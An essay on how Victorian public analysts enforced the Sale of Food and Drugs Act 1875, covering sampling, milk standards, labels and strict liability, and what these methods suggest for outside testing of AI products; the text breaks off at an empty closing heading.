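# Public analysts and the Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875 as a model for testing AI products

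## From food scandals to the 1875 Act, and the question for AI

The Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875 gave local authorities in Britain and Ireland a way to catch sellers of bad food. An officer bought an article as an ordinary customer would. A public analyst, a scientist appointed by the local authority to test food and certify the result, then examined it. If the article failed the test, the officer could take the seller before the magistrates. For the Act's main offence, the officer did not have to prove that the seller knew anything was wrong.

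AI products now reach huge numbers of people who, like Victorian shoppers, cannot easily test what they are buying. The product a customer uses is a model together with the instructions, filters, tools and interface that a company has put around it, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot or a homework tutor on a phone. The 1875 system is a possible model for checking such products because it worked without the seller's cooperation and required little insight into the seller's intentions. The 1875 Act was Parliament's third attempt in fifteen years, and the failures of the first two explain much of its design.

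### Accum, Hassall and the *Lancet* reports

Adulteration means debasing food, usually by adding something cheaper or removing something valuable. *Sophistication detected* (Atkins, 1991), a history of fraud in the milk trade, links the growth of adulteration from the mid-eighteenth century to urban life. Townspeople bought from strangers, knew less than their grandparents about what farm produce should look like, and often had little choice of shop.

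The chemist Friedrich Accum brought food adulteration to wide attention in 1820 with a treatise that described poisonous adulterants and how to detect them. He also named culprits, according to the trade magazine Seed World. The following year, a scandal over alleged thefts from a library ruined his reputation and he left the country. The issue did not resurface for more than twenty years.

Food adulteration became a public issue again through an argument about coffee. In 1850 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, told Parliament that nobody could detect chicory in ground coffee. Arthur Hill Hassall, a doctor skilled with the microscope, showed that he could. Thomas Wakley, the editor of the medical weekly *The Lancet*, then commissioned Hassall to examine the food and drugs on sale in London. From 1851 to 1854 the journal printed the results with the names and addresses of the sellers,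 honest and dishonest alike.

*Cuando alimentarse era peligroso para la salud* (Canales and Carbajal, 2012) adds up the published reports. Of 2,077 samples, 1,265 (61%) were adulterated. All 49 samples of bread failed (bakers used alum to whiten it), as did all 42 of mustard and 168 of the 203 of coffee. Of 101 samples of coloured sweets, 87 contained toxic dyes. Only 5 of 52 samples of wheat flour failed.

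Two trusted buyers had collected the samples anonymously, a practice the later Acts would build on. The choice of what to buy was less careful. There were four times as many samples of coffee as of bread, a far more important food, because the coffee and chicory question was in the news, and the buyers only sometimes tried to cover different kinds of shop and different districts. The 61% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of London's food was bad. The reports were more reliable as evidence against particular shops. None of the few legal complaints against *The Lancet* succeeded, although the journal's critics said that the cost of legal action had deterred many traders.

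Hassall defined adulteration as the intentional addition, for gain or deceit, of a substance that the article's name did not reveal. This definition reasonably separated fraud from accidental contamination, but in criminal law it would require a prosecutor to prove the seller's intent.

### The Acts of 1860 and 1872

A House of Commons select committee confirmed Hassall's findings in 1856, and in 1860 Parliament passed the first general Act against adulteration. It allowed local authorities to appoint analysts but did not require them to, and no officer had the job of taking samples. Enforcement depended on a customer suspecting a shop, paying for an analysis and complaining to a magistrate.

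Members of Parliament foresaw these problems in a debate in February 1860, recorded in Hansard, the official report of parliamentary proceedings. Cave doubted that a poor man could go back to his usual shop after making such a complaint. Roebuck objected that the prosecutor would have to show that the food contained something injurious and that the seller knew it. To address Cave's concern, Walter suggested that the inspectors who already checked weights and measures could buy the samples, sparing customers a disagreeable duty. Parliament did not take up his suggestion that year.

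By Atkins's count, authorities across the United Kingdom appointed only seven public analysts in the next twelve years, and few were active. Atkins calls the Act little more than a "dead letter". The exception was Dublin, where the analyst, Dr C. A. Cameron, secured many convictions and his department took five times as many milk samples in a decade as the rest of the kingdom put together. Even in Dublin, the question of whether sellers knew their goods were adulterated hindered prosecutions. According to Hansard, an MP named Sullivan later told the Commons that the city analyst had repeatedly taken sellers of poisonous sweets to court, and that they had always managed to pass the blame to the manufacturers.

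The 1872 Act dealt with the sampling problem by letting inspectors buy food and send it for analysis. The law therefore no longer relied on the public, whose "ignorance or apathy" The Spectator described in its August 1874 article *The Prevention of Food Adulteration*. Many places still had no analyst. The same article counted analysts in 26 of 171 boroughs, and in February 1875 the minister responsible, Sclater-Booth, told the Commons that 34 of 54 counties had one (Hansard).

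Accounts conflict on what a prosecutor had to prove under the 1872 Act. Atkins writes that the prosecution had to show deliberate intent. But according to Hansard, when the Duke of Richmond introduced the 1875 Bill in the Lords, he said retailers complained of being punished for adulteration they had neither carried out nor known about. The most likely explanation is that the courts applied the Act more strictly than its wording suggested. The Act referred to wilful adulteration, but according to the *British Food Journal* of 1952, the High Court decided that sellers had a duty to know whether their goods were pure. Magistrates then convicted many traders, and the trade began to campaign for a change in the law.

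The government responded in 1874 with another select committee. It reported that the 1872 Act had done real good and that the public were now "cheated rather than poisoned", but accepted that retailers had suffered for faults that were not theirs. The Spectator, summarising the report that July, thought the chief defect was the lack of money to hire competent analysts, and said that accused traders were often right when they claimed that the analysts did not understand their business. The 1872 Act had also left "adulteration" undefined, and judges disagreed about what it meant.

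### How "knowingly" went out of the Bill

Sclater-Booth's draftsman tried to define adulteration and gave up. The 1875 Bill instead listed what a seller must not do. In several places, its first version made sellers guilty only if they had acted "knowingly", and much of the argument in the Commons was about that word.

Sandford, who had sat on the select committee, said it was "notorious" that courts could not convict when the law required proof of knowledge. Fielden predicted that the Act would be quite inoperative. Forsyth, on the other side, said the House had no wish to punish accidents. W. E. Forster wanted the requirement removed for people who did the mixing but kept for those who only sold the goods. He asked how a village shopkeeper could know for certain whether a wholesaler's goods were pure, and he thought a £50 fine for selling impure goods unknowingly was unreasonable.

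Both sides had a point. It is hard to prove that a seller knew food was adulterated, because guilty and innocent sellers alike will deny it, and only the seller has the evidence that would settle the question. But if an officer does not have to prove knowledge, courts will sometimes convict sellers who were not to blame.

The text that became law, the Irish Statute Book's *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875*, no longer contains the word, and the answer depends on the offence. Selling food that someone had mixed with an ingredient injurious to health carried a fine of up to £50, and a second offence carried up to six months in prison with hard labour. The burden of proof for this offence had moved from the prosecutor to the accused, who could avoid conviction by proving that he did not know of the mixing and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The lesser and much broader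 offence was selling food that was not of the "nature, substance, and quality" that the customer had asked for. It carried a fine of up to £20, and the Act did not mention knowledge for this offence. A retailer could still avoid conviction by producing a written warranty from the supplier, provided that he had no reason to doubt it and had sold the goods unchanged.

Lawyers call this second type of offence a strict liability offence. The prosecutor need not prove intent, knowledge or carelessness for at least one element of the offence, although the accused may still have a defence. Atkins treats the change as the trade's biggest defeat, when "let the buyer beware" gave way to "let the seller beware".

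### From the shop counter to the magistrates

Suppose an inspector walked into a grocer's in 1876 and asked for half a pound of ground coffee. A grocer who refused to sell it risked a fine of up to £10. After the sale, the inspector had to say that the coffee was for the public analyst and offer to divide it on the spot into three parts, each marked and sealed. The grocer kept one part, the inspector kept another, and the third went to the analyst, who tested it and wrote a certificate of the result.

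If the certificate pointed to an offence, the inspector could bring a case before the local magistrates. The certificate was sufficient evidence of the facts in it unless the grocer required the analyst to appear as a witness. If the two sides disputed the analysis, either could ask the magistrates to send a sample to the government chemists at Somerset House in London, who acted as referee and issued their own certificate.

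Several of these steps answered earlier complaints. Officers bought the samples, among them the inspectors of weights and measures whom Walter had suggested in 1860. *The Spectator* had called it vexatious that accused traders could not give independent analytical evidence in their defence, and the grocer could now send a sealed third of the coffee to his own chemist. He and his wife could also testify, which the previous law had not allowed.

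### Why an AI product is not a jar of coffee

The procedure works for coffee because one spoonful from a well-mixed jar is much like the next, the inspector can take the jar away, and its contents will still be there at the hearing. AI products differ on all three points.

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. A small change in the question's wording can have the same effect. One bad answer proves that the product can fail, but it does not establish the failure rate, which is the share of a defined set of uses in which the product breaks a stated standard. Food also varied, though not with the wording of the customer's order. Milk differs from cow to cow and from morning to evening, and the 1874 committee found that some analysts had treated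 milk sellers unfairly by ignoring this.

Most AI products also run on machines that the seller owns or rents, so the customer receives the answers but not the system that produced them. An officer could give copies of a conversation to the seller and to a referee, but the referee could only read it, whereas the chemists at Somerset House could test the coffee again. The seller can also see every request, including the officer's. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and an officer could keep a copy of one, but it would lack the instructions and filters that a particular product adds.

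A company can also update an AI product overnight without telling anyone, by swapping the model, rewriting its instructions or loosening a filter. By the time a case came to court, the product the officer had tested might no longer exist.

The firm that makes an AI model (the developer) is often not the firm that builds it into a product and offers it to customers (the deployer). A small deployer may be in the position of Forster's village shopkeeper, knowing as little about the inside of the model as a grocer knew about a chest of tea.

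### The comparison people usually make

Writers who draw lessons for AI from food and drug law have mostly studied how the United States regulates medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines that model at length, following calls in 2023 for stronger checks on AI before release. The institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* cites several earlier positions. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of requiring a government licence to deploy the most advanced models widely, Thierer and Chilson argued against licensing and an "FDA for algorithms", and a January 2022 poll found 52% support for a regulator to approve certain AI systems in advance.

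The argument continued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), an opinion piece that opposed a reported plan for a government veto over new models on the ground that FDA approval had held back promising medicines. The FDA itself regulates AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a new approach to devices that use generative AI, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. In Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, has argued that AI regulation will need independent institutions with adequate resources and statutory backing, which the analysts of 1860 lacked.

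Nobody seems to have published a comparison with the British public analysts, so any view of how their methods would work for AI must be inferred from the historical record. The basic difference from the FDA's model is that a Victorian grocer could sell coffee without an analyst's approval, though any customer might turn out to be an inspector. Parliament made an exception for imported tea, which customs officers could examine and hold at the port. Because this system does not delay new products, the *Examiner*'s objection largely doesn't apply to it. The drawback is that some customers will have bought the bad coffee before anyone tests it.

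Whether such a system could work for AI depends on two questions. Can an outsider who samples an AI product as an ordinary customer gather evidence that a court could rely on, when its answers vary, the seller runs the machines and the product may change within a week? And if the evidence is good enough, should the seller be guilty without proof that anyone at the company intended the failure or knew about it?

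## The standard: what counts as a faulty product

An officer can show that a product is faulty only if there is a standard to judge it against. For most foods, the 1875 Act based that standard on what the customer had asked for. Section 6 made it an offence to sell, "to the prejudice of the purchaser", any food or drug that was not "of the nature, substance, and quality of the article demanded".

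### What section 6 covered

The Act did not specify what mustard or cocoa should contain, so magistrates had to work out what a customer who asked for mustard expected, and whether the grocer had supplied it.

A sale could "prejudice" a customer without making anyone ill, which Atkins counts as a new idea in 1875. Someone who paid for butter and got margarine had lost out, even if the margarine was wholesome. The High Court later applied the test to an ordinary buyer, so a seller could not escape liability because one customer had special knowledge of the goods.

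The Act did not define "nature", "substance" or "quality", and the three overlap. Roughly, beet sugar dyed yellow to pass for Demerara was of the wrong nature, watered whisky was of the wrong substance, and half-skimmed milk was of the wrong quality. Because the Act joined the three words with "and", sellers could argue that food had to fail on all three counts. Parliament's *Sale of Food and Drugs Act Amendment Act, 1879* made one defect enough. Much of the wording has lasted. In a case that Lord Justice Kennedy heard on appeal in 2003, Nottingham's prosecutor had accused a pub of selling whisky and gin "not of the substance demanded".

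Food could be judged faulty even if nobody had added anything to it. In 1892 the High Court held that a milk seller had to stop the cream from separating during delivery. In 1902 it held that milk straight from the cow could be below the quality demanded if the cow was ill or the farmer had milked it badly. *Adulteration of Food* (2007), an online copy of a manual from the early 1900s, reports both rulings. They suit AI products quite well, because a wrong answer is rarely something that anyone added.

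Section 6 had four exceptions, and a seller who relied on one had to prove it:

- A seller could add a harmless ingredient that the food needed for its production, carriage or consumption, but not to increase its bulk fraudulently or hide poor quality.
- Proprietary medicines were exempt, as were patented foods and drugs that matched the specification in the patent.
- Compound foods and drugs came under a separate rule, that the ingredients had to match what the customer had asked for.
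- The Act excused foreign matter that got in unavoidably while someone was collecting or preparing the food.

AI companies would probably rely on the last of these and argue that wrong answers are like grit in flour. That argument has some force, because every current language model makes errors. But a court could judge whether errors occur "unavoidably" by comparing the product with those of other makers. If similar products get 1 answer in 200 wrong and this one gets 1 in 20 wrong, most of its errors were avoidable.

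A harder problem is that a trade's own habits can influence what a court decides customers have asked for. In 1902 the High Court heard an appeal from a grocer whom magistrates had convicted of selling marmalade containing 13% starch glucose. The lower court had found that people who ask for marmalade want oranges boiled with cane or beet sugar. Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice, disagreed. Many manufacturers had used glucose for fifteen years, the law set no standard for marmalade, and the glucose stopped it from crystallising, so the customer had if anything received a better product. The High Court quashed the conviction. An AI company could similarly argue that if every chatbot on the market sometimes invents sources, a customer who asks for a chatbot is asking for a product that does so. Its case would be weaker than the grocer's, because nobody thinks invented sources improve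 a chatbot.

### Putting numbers on milk

Parliament set very few numerical limits itself, and for most foods the analysts had to choose their own. Spirits were an exception. The 1879 Act let publicans water down brandy, whisky and rum to 25 degrees under proof, and gin to 35, where "proof" is a standard strength of alcohol (UK Parliament).

Analysts needed a limit for milk more than for anything else, because milk is already mostly water. The manual puts the average at 4% fat, 8.8% other solids (sugar, protein and minerals) and about 87% water. But individual samples ranged from 1.04% to 12.52% fat and from 4.90% to 10.60% other solids, and the dairy chemist Droop Richmond considered all of them undoubtedly genuine. An analyst who found 2.5% fat in a jug of milk could not tell from that alone whether the dairyman had removed some cream or the cow gave milk low in fat. The mixed milk of a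 whole herd varies much less, which made a limit workable.

The analysts formed a professional society in 1874 and agreed on minimums for milk of 9% non-fat solids and 2.5% fat. In 1886 they changed the figures to 8.5% and 3%, because laboratory methods had improved and chemists were now getting more fat out of the same milk. A limit like this is valid only for the method of measurement used to set it, and the same would be true of a limit on an AI product's failure rate. The same chatbot will have a higher measured failure rate if a stricter examiner replaces a lenient one.

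Not every analyst kept to the society's figures, and the government's referees at Somerset House used lower ones. Atkins gives the referees' minimum fat content for milk as 2.5% until 1894, then 2.7%, and 3% only from 1899. The referees wanted to allow for cows that gave thin but genuine milk, such as those fed on brewers' grains. Between 1875 and 1894 they disagreed with the public analysts in a quarter of the cases that reached them. By 1882 the difference in standards had come up in the Commons, where Lord Eustace Cecil asked whether the government would raise the standard for milk and butter (Hansard).

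One sample from 1897 shows what this did to a prosecution. "Added water" is a calculated figure, and it depends on what the analyst assumes the milk was like beforehand. Suppose the poorest genuine milk has 8.5% non-fat solids and a sample has 8%. The sample then has as much of these solids as 94.1 parts of the poorest milk (8 ÷ 8.5), so the analyst reports 5.9% added water. Start from richer milk and the same sample appears to contain more water. St James's, Westminster Medical Officer of Health's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster* sets out what three analysts made of portions of the same milk:

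| Analyst | Solids used in the calculation | Milk used for comparison | Added water certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Edmunds, for the prosecution | 11% total solids | Good average milk, 12.5% total solids | 12% |
| The seller's analyst | 7.72% non-fat solids | Poorest passable milk, 8.5% non-fat solids | At least 9% |
| Government Laboratory | 8.20% non-fat solids | Poorest passable milk, 8.5% non-fat solids | At least 3% |

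All three had found nearly the same total solids, between 10.86% and 10.94%. Edmunds had measured 8.25% non-fat solids, and if he had compared that with the poorest passable milk he too would have reported about 3%. His complaint, in the same officer's report, was that the government's certificate did not make its standard of comparison clear, which suggested to the magistrate that the chemists disagreed about the milk. (The seller's analyst really did get a different result, having used another process to separate the fat.)

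Parliament's solution was the *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1899*, which let a government department, the Board of Agriculture, set the figures. The Board's *Sale of Milk Regulations, 1901* adopted the analysts' 3% and 8.5%. If a sample fell below either figure, the court had to presume that the milk was not genuine "until the contrary is proved". This presumptive limit let the prosecutor rely on a number without an argument between experts, while a farmer whose cows really did give thin milk could still bring evidence of it.

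### How the limit became a target

If a limit is low enough for an honest farmer with poor cows to meet, a dishonest farmer whose cows give rich milk can add some water and still pass. The City of London Medical Officer of Health's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London, City of* (1902) describes a sample with 5.95% fat and points out that a dealer could have mixed it with almost its own quantity of water and still met the fat limit. But the limit on non-fat solids allowed much less water. The highest figure for non-fat solids in that set of samples was 9.19%, and adding 8 parts of water to 100 parts of milk would have brought even that down to the 8.5% limit.

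Adding skimmed milk worked much better. The manual's average whole milk has 4% fat and 8.8% other solids, and its average machine-skimmed milk has 0.3% fat and 9% other solids. Mixing 73 gallons of the whole milk with 27 gallons of the skimmed gives milk with 3% fat and about 8.85% other solids. The mixture passes both tests and scores slightly higher than the whole milk on other solids.

The trade called this "toning". The City of London Medical Officer of Health quoted the Local Government Board as reporting for 1908/9 that the heavy adulteration of thirty years earlier had practically disappeared but that toning was increasing. The average fat content of the City's samples fell from 4% in 1902 to 3.17% in 1910. The season may explain part of the fall, since the 1902 samples were taken in March and many of the 1910 ones in June, but it does not easily explain a sample taken on 13 June 1910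 with exactly 3.00% fat and 8.50% other solids.

Some magistrates made things worse by treating 3% fat as the average for milk and accepting anything within 5 or 10% of that figure. Parliament eventually stopped relying on the number alone, and a later Act prohibited adding skimmed milk to milk for sale, whatever the fat content of the result (City of London Medical Officer of Health).

An AI company could tone its product similarly. Suppose the law allowed a homework tutor to get 2% of questions wrong, and the company had a good model that got 0.5% wrong and a cheaper one that got 6% wrong. It could send 27% of pupils' questions to the cheaper model and stay within the limit, but pupils who got that model would receive wrong answers at three times the permitted rate. Section 9 of the 1875 Act addressed a similar problem by making it an offence to sell food from which someone had removed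 a valuable part, unless the seller disclosed the removal. An AI version might require a company to tell customers when it answers them with a weaker model than the one it advertises.

### Labels and disclaimers

Under section 8, a seller who supplied a legible label stating that the food was mixed committed no offence, provided that the added ingredient was harmless and that he did not intend to increase the bulk fraudulently or hide poor quality. The label did not have to give proportions. The courts also accepted notices on the wall. In Sandys v Small (1878), a publican who had put up a placard about his diluted spirits escaped conviction because the customer had seen it.

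Sellers could escape conviction for a great deal by declaring it on the label. In 1907 an MP complained about a shilling-a-pound mixture that was 70% chicory. The reply was that magistrates had dismissed the case because the bag was labelled as coffee and chicory and they saw no intention to defraud (Hansard, 1907). The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Stoke Newington* describes a failed prosecution over "milk blended butter", which contained more than 20% water when the accepted maximum for butter was 16%. The magistrate thought the sellers had declared this sufficiently. The medical officer thought such declarations conveyed little or nothing to 99 buyers out of 100, and wanted the grocer to have to call it watered butter.

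The 1899 Act had tightened the rule a little by requiring that the notice that the food was mixed not be obscured by anything else on the label. But Parliament exempted registered trade marks and any label in continuous use for seven years, which protected established products.

The courts took a harder line in a case from Hampstead. In 1924 officers bought spirits at 46 public houses, and 17 samples were below the legal strength, according to the Hampstead Medical Officer of Health's *Report for the year 1925 of the Medical Officer of Health* (1925). The council prosecuted 16 of the sellers. It did not prosecute the other because a notice on the vessel stated that the whisky was no weaker than 43 degrees under proof, and the whisky was slightly stronger than that. The first defendant relied on a notice in the bar that advertised the "same superior quality as heretofore" but stated that,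 to comply with the Food and Drugs Acts, the spirits were now sold as diluted, with "no alcoholic strength guaranteed".

The magistrates found this ambiguous and misleading, and the High Court dismissed the publican's appeal. The judges held that a seller must tell the buyer in substance that he is not getting what he asked for. Magistrates had to decide in each case whether a notice made this clear to an average customer, who probably knew nothing of the Acts. The judges refused to approve any standard wording, because a seller could then evade the law by hanging it up. When officers took more samples of spirits in 1925, none was below the limit and no bar displayed a notice (Hampstead Medical Officer of Health).

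Many chatbots show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the box where the customer types. This line would probably fail the Hampstead test, since it has the same faults as the Hampstead notice. It covers everything the product does, it gives no figure, and the company often displays it alongside claims about how capable the product is. A customer who asks a tax chatbot for a filing deadline and gets the wrong date can't tell from the line that the date is wrong, because the same words appear under correct answers.

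The companies can fairly reply that a publican can measure his rum and tell the customer how weak it is, whereas they do not know which of their products' answers are wrong. But they can find out roughly how often the answers are wrong. A notice that the product gave the wrong deadline in 3 of every 100 test questions would be much closer to the whisky notice that the council accepted. Section 8 never protected a seller who had added something injurious, and on the same principle even a precise notice should not protect a company whose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine.

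### What an AI customer asks for

When a Victorian shopper asked for coffee, everyone in the shop knew roughly what that meant. It is less clear what the customer of a general chatbot has "demanded". If the demand is whatever the customer types, every wrong answer is a faulty sale, and any company with millions of users commits thousands of offences a day. If the demand is for the service as a whole, no single answer proves much, and a vague description of the service makes it hard to prove anything.

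The difficulty is smaller when the product has a definite purpose. A parent who pays for an AI maths tutor for a 14-year-old wants correct maths at that level, and a bank's customers want its chatbot to state the bank's charges correctly. Magistrates could judge what these people expect about as well as they judged what buyers of mustard expected. So the food model fits these products better than it fits general chatbots, for which the law would have to pick out particular uses.

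The law could set the standard in at least three ways. It could hold sellers to their own claims, ban certain outputs or functions, or publish a limit on the failure rate for a defined use.

Holding sellers to their claims takes the least work, because the seller has already written the standard. The 1875 Act, for example, required patented foods and drugs to match their patents. If a company advertises that its AI tutor follows the national curriculum, an officer can check whether it does. Sellers will probably respond by claiming less. After the campaign against dyed sugar, the risk of prosecution was so great that grocers almost stopped using the name "Demerara". An AI company could likewise stop calling its product a tutor and call it a study companion. That would be somewhat more honest, but pupils would still get the same wrong answers.

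An outright ban suits harms that nobody would accept, however rarely they occurred. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The National Law Review reported in July that the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act. An officer would not need a failure rate for an app built and sold to undress people in photographs, because the app is illegal if it does what it advertises. A general image generator is harder to judge. If it refuses 999 such requests and complies with the next, it could be seen as a banned product or as a lawful one with an imperfect filter. If the rule depended on how good the filter was, officers would again need to measure a failure rate.

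A published limit on the failure rate is the closest equivalent of the milk regulations. For the maths tutor, a regulator might publish the topics and kinds of question, define what counts as a wrong answer, and set a limit of 2 wrong answers in 100. If the tutor exceeded the limit, a court would presume it faulty, and the seller could try to prove otherwise, for instance by showing that the questions fell outside the use it had sold the tutor for. The regulator would also have to publish a marking method, or two honest testers could disagree as much as the three chemists did in 1897. It would need separate limits for the most serious errors, so that a seller could not offset dangerous answers with many easy correct ones.

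The limit would also need regular revision, because AI products improve quickly. A limit that is generous for one year's models could allow bad products two years later. The 1899 arrangement has an advantage here, because the Board of Agriculture could change its regulations without a new Act.

These approaches work best together. A ban can deal with the worst outputs, and a failure limit can deal with products that have a definite purpose. The seller's own claims may be the only standard available for a general chatbot.

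### Where the figures could come from

Some of the best-known AI standards contain no figures of this kind. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company could meet them and still sell an AI tutor that gets a tenth of its sums wrong, just as a dairy could keep excellent records and still sell thin milk.

AILuminate is closer to what a regulator would need. MLCommons, an industry consortium, described version 1.0 of the benchmark in 2025. It tests how chatbots respond to prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and grades each chatbot by the share of its answers that break a written standard. The top grade requires fewer than 1 such answer in 1,000. The lower grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a set of reference models, which is a little like judging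 a dairy's milk against the average dairy's.

AILuminate could supply a figure for harmful answers, but it does not measure whether a tutor's maths is right or a bank's chatbot quotes the correct charges. Somebody would have to write a test for each such use. AILuminate's top grade is also not legally binding. It has roughly the status that the public analysts' figures had in 1874, when a professional body had agreed on them but the government's own chemists were free to use others. The figures for milk became law 27 years later.

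## Taking the sample: buying as an ordinary customer

The 1875 Act let two groups have food tested. Under section 12, any customer could pay the public analyst up to 10s 6d to test a purchase and issue a certificate, and could then prosecute the seller. Under section 13, certain officials could "procure" samples at the local authority's expense. The Irish Statute Book lists these officials as medical officers of health, police constables, and inspectors of nuisances, of markets, and of weights and measures.

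Few customers used section 12. The maximum fee was most of a week's wages for a farm labourer, and a customer who suspected nothing had no reason to pay it. In one *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Hanover Square*, from the Vestry of the Parish of Saint George, private purchasers supplied only 2 of the 148 samples. Atkins found that they were rare across the country, so in practice the system depended on officers.

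### Making the seller sell

Section 17 set a £10 fine for refusing to sell to an officer, but only if the officer had offered the price and had asked for no more than the analysis reasonably required.

Sellers looked for ways round this. The East Ham medical officer's report for 1899 describes one who grabbed the sample back after the sale and would not return it. Magistrates fined him 40s, and the High Court dismissed his appeal. A second seller handed over the milk but refused the money, saying it was a gift, and was also fined 40s. Another report, held by the Wellcome Library, describes a man who emptied his can into the gully when the inspector approached, and was fined 10s with 2s costs.

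In one of the East Ham cases, a milkman served the inspector a pint from a small can in his barrow. The inspector asked for milk from the large churn instead, but the milkman refused, and magistrates fined him £5. The inspector worried that a dishonest milkman could carry a little pure milk for inspectors and sell watered milk to everyone else.

Refusing to sell to an inspector could be a sensible choice for a guilty seller, because the maximum fine was £10, compared with £20 for selling food that was not what the customer had asked for. In 1899 the UK Parliament made it riskier to interfere with inspectors. Anyone who wilfully obstructed or bribed an inspector could be fined up to £20 for a first offence and £100 for a third.

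An AI company that recognizes an officer can refuse to sell by closing the account. It can also, like the milkman, serve the officer something better than its customers get, in this case a better model. A law based on section 17 would need to forbid both. Forbidding the second matters more, because the officer would notice a closed account but might not notice a different model.

Parliament also let officers take samples from higher up the supply chain. Under the amending Act of 1879, an officer could take a sample of milk where a supplier was delivering it under contract, and prosecute as if he had bought it himself (UK Parliament). This helped an authority find out whether a dairyman's milk was already watered when it reached him. An equivalent for AI would let officers test a model as the developer supplies it, before a deployer builds it into a product.

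### The buyer who only wanted a test

Officers' power to buy samples nearly failed in Scotland because of the phrase "to the prejudice of the purchaser". By February 1878, five judges of Scotland's highest criminal court had ruled that an officer who bought bad food for analysis was not prejudiced, because the food still served his purpose. An MP named Anderson asked whether the government would act to stop the law becoming a dead letter, according to UK Parliament's Hansard for 12 February 1878. The Lord Advocate, the government's chief lawyer in Scotland, admitted that the ruling would in practice end prosecutions there under section 6, according to Hansard for 23 May 1878.

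A medical officer's summary for the Vestry of the Parish of Saint George gives more of the judges' reasoning. They thought that Parliament had provided for compulsory purchase only when food was injurious to health. If this view had spread to England, a dairyman could have watered milk freely as long as only an officer could prove it.

The English courts took the opposite view. According to a later report to the Vestry of the Parish of Saint George, they held that "the purchaser" meant purchasers in general, so selling bad food to an inspector prejudiced the public. The vestry had delayed a case over milk with 11 or 12% added water until the judges decided, and it then obtained a conviction. An inspector employed by the dairymen's own trade association had brought in the sample. Parliament settled the point for both countries in 1879, when it barred sellers from pleading that the buyer "having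 bought only for analysis, was not prejudiced".

AI companies already make a related argument. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement and showed the court passages of its articles that OpenAI's models had reproduced. OpenAI replied in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used deceptive prompts that normal people do not use.

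A company may raise two objections to such a test, and the 1879 Act deals with only the first. The first is that the tester was not misled, because the tester already knew the right answer. The Victorian response is that other customers will not know it. The second is that no other customer would have asked the question. This objection did not arise over milk, because an inspector asked for a pint in the same words as everyone else. But an officer testing a chatbot chooses the words, and with enough effort can probably make any chatbot say something foolish.

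The fairest rule would require an officer's requests to resemble those that the product's customers send. An AI maths tutor should have to answer a badly spelled question from a 14-year-old, but not a page of instructions designed to confuse it. The rule would need an exception for outputs that the law bans outright. People who want a fake nude image of a classmate will look for wording that works and share it with others, so elaborate prompts are part of the ordinary use of a product that can make one.

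Magistrates did not always follow the spirit of the 1879 Act. The Wellcome Collection's *The Chief Inspector's annual report on the work of the sanitary department* (1900) records a London case over butter containing 92% foreign fat. The agent who bought it admitted that she had bought samples at the shop before and knew what kind of trade it did. The magistrate ruled that she could not be prejudiced by the sale and dismissed the summons. The ruling was awkward for inspectors, because repeat visits were by then the best way to catch a dishonest grocer.

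### Strangers got the real butter

Shopkeepers adulterated food more for their regular customers than for strangers. Atkins gives this as a reason to think the official figures understate fraud, since officers took most of the samples. He also notes that many of the poorest customers owed the shopkeeper money and were in a weak position to complain.

Shopkeepers in the London borough of Islington who sold margarine as butter were especially careful. When a stranger came in, they often sent someone into the street to look for the inspector, according to the Metropolitan Borough of Islington's *Fifty-fourth annual report on the health and sanitary condition* (1909). New counter staff sold everyone real butter until they knew the customers. Shops sometimes sold butter even to regular customers, so an agent who had received margarine several times could get butter on the day of the official purchase.

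Inspectors responded by taking informal samples, bought without the steps the Act required for a prosecution. Nobody could be convicted on an informal sample, but inspectors used the results to decide where to take formal ones. In 1909 Islington's inspector, Tom Burrell, took 155 informal samples of butter, found that 24 were margarine, and then had formal samples bought. His agents first had to shop at a place for some time. The Metropolitan Borough of Islington's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Islington* (1913) explains that they also had to buy tea, sugar, eggs and bacon, because the sellers passed off margarine only on people they knew well. Sellers always gave margarine to children, though, because they were confident that nobody would put a child in the witness box.

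The size of a purchase could also reveal that the buyer was an inspector. For a formal sample he had to buy enough to divide into three, and few people bought drugs in such quantities. The City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London* (1911) records that 122 of the year's 1,209 samples were informal, up from 72 the year before. Twelve of the 122 were small purchases of drugs, made because a larger one "would have excited suspicion".

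Informal sampling worked, but it took a lot of work. Burrell made nearly 1,000 visits to shops in 1909 to get 471 informal samples. In the Metropolitan Borough of Islington's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Islington* (1912), he wrote that a simple official purchase rarely caught habitual adulterators, and that 55.5% of the year's prosecutions had come directly from his informal work. In late 1913, agents of the Irish Board of Agriculture spent two months secretly sampling the borough's shops to protect the reputation of Irish butter. They found 76 people who persistently sold margarine as butter.

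Sellers adapted again. Burrell reported that they now commonly handed over the substitute in a package with a declaration on it, which protected them from prosecution in most cases (Metropolitan Borough of Islington). This was an improvement for customers who read the package, because they could see that they had been given a substitute.

The method of sampling also affected the statistics. When other work stopped Burrell from taking informal samples in the winter of 1911–12, the share of official samples that failed fell to a little over 4%, which he believed was the lowest in the borough's history. He warned that the fall was partly real and partly due to the break in his informal work. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it mixed questions chosen to catch a suspected fault with questions chosen to represent ordinary use. It could use the first kind to justify a closer look at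 a product, but it would need to measure the product's failure rate from the second kind alone.

### The regular customers of an AI product

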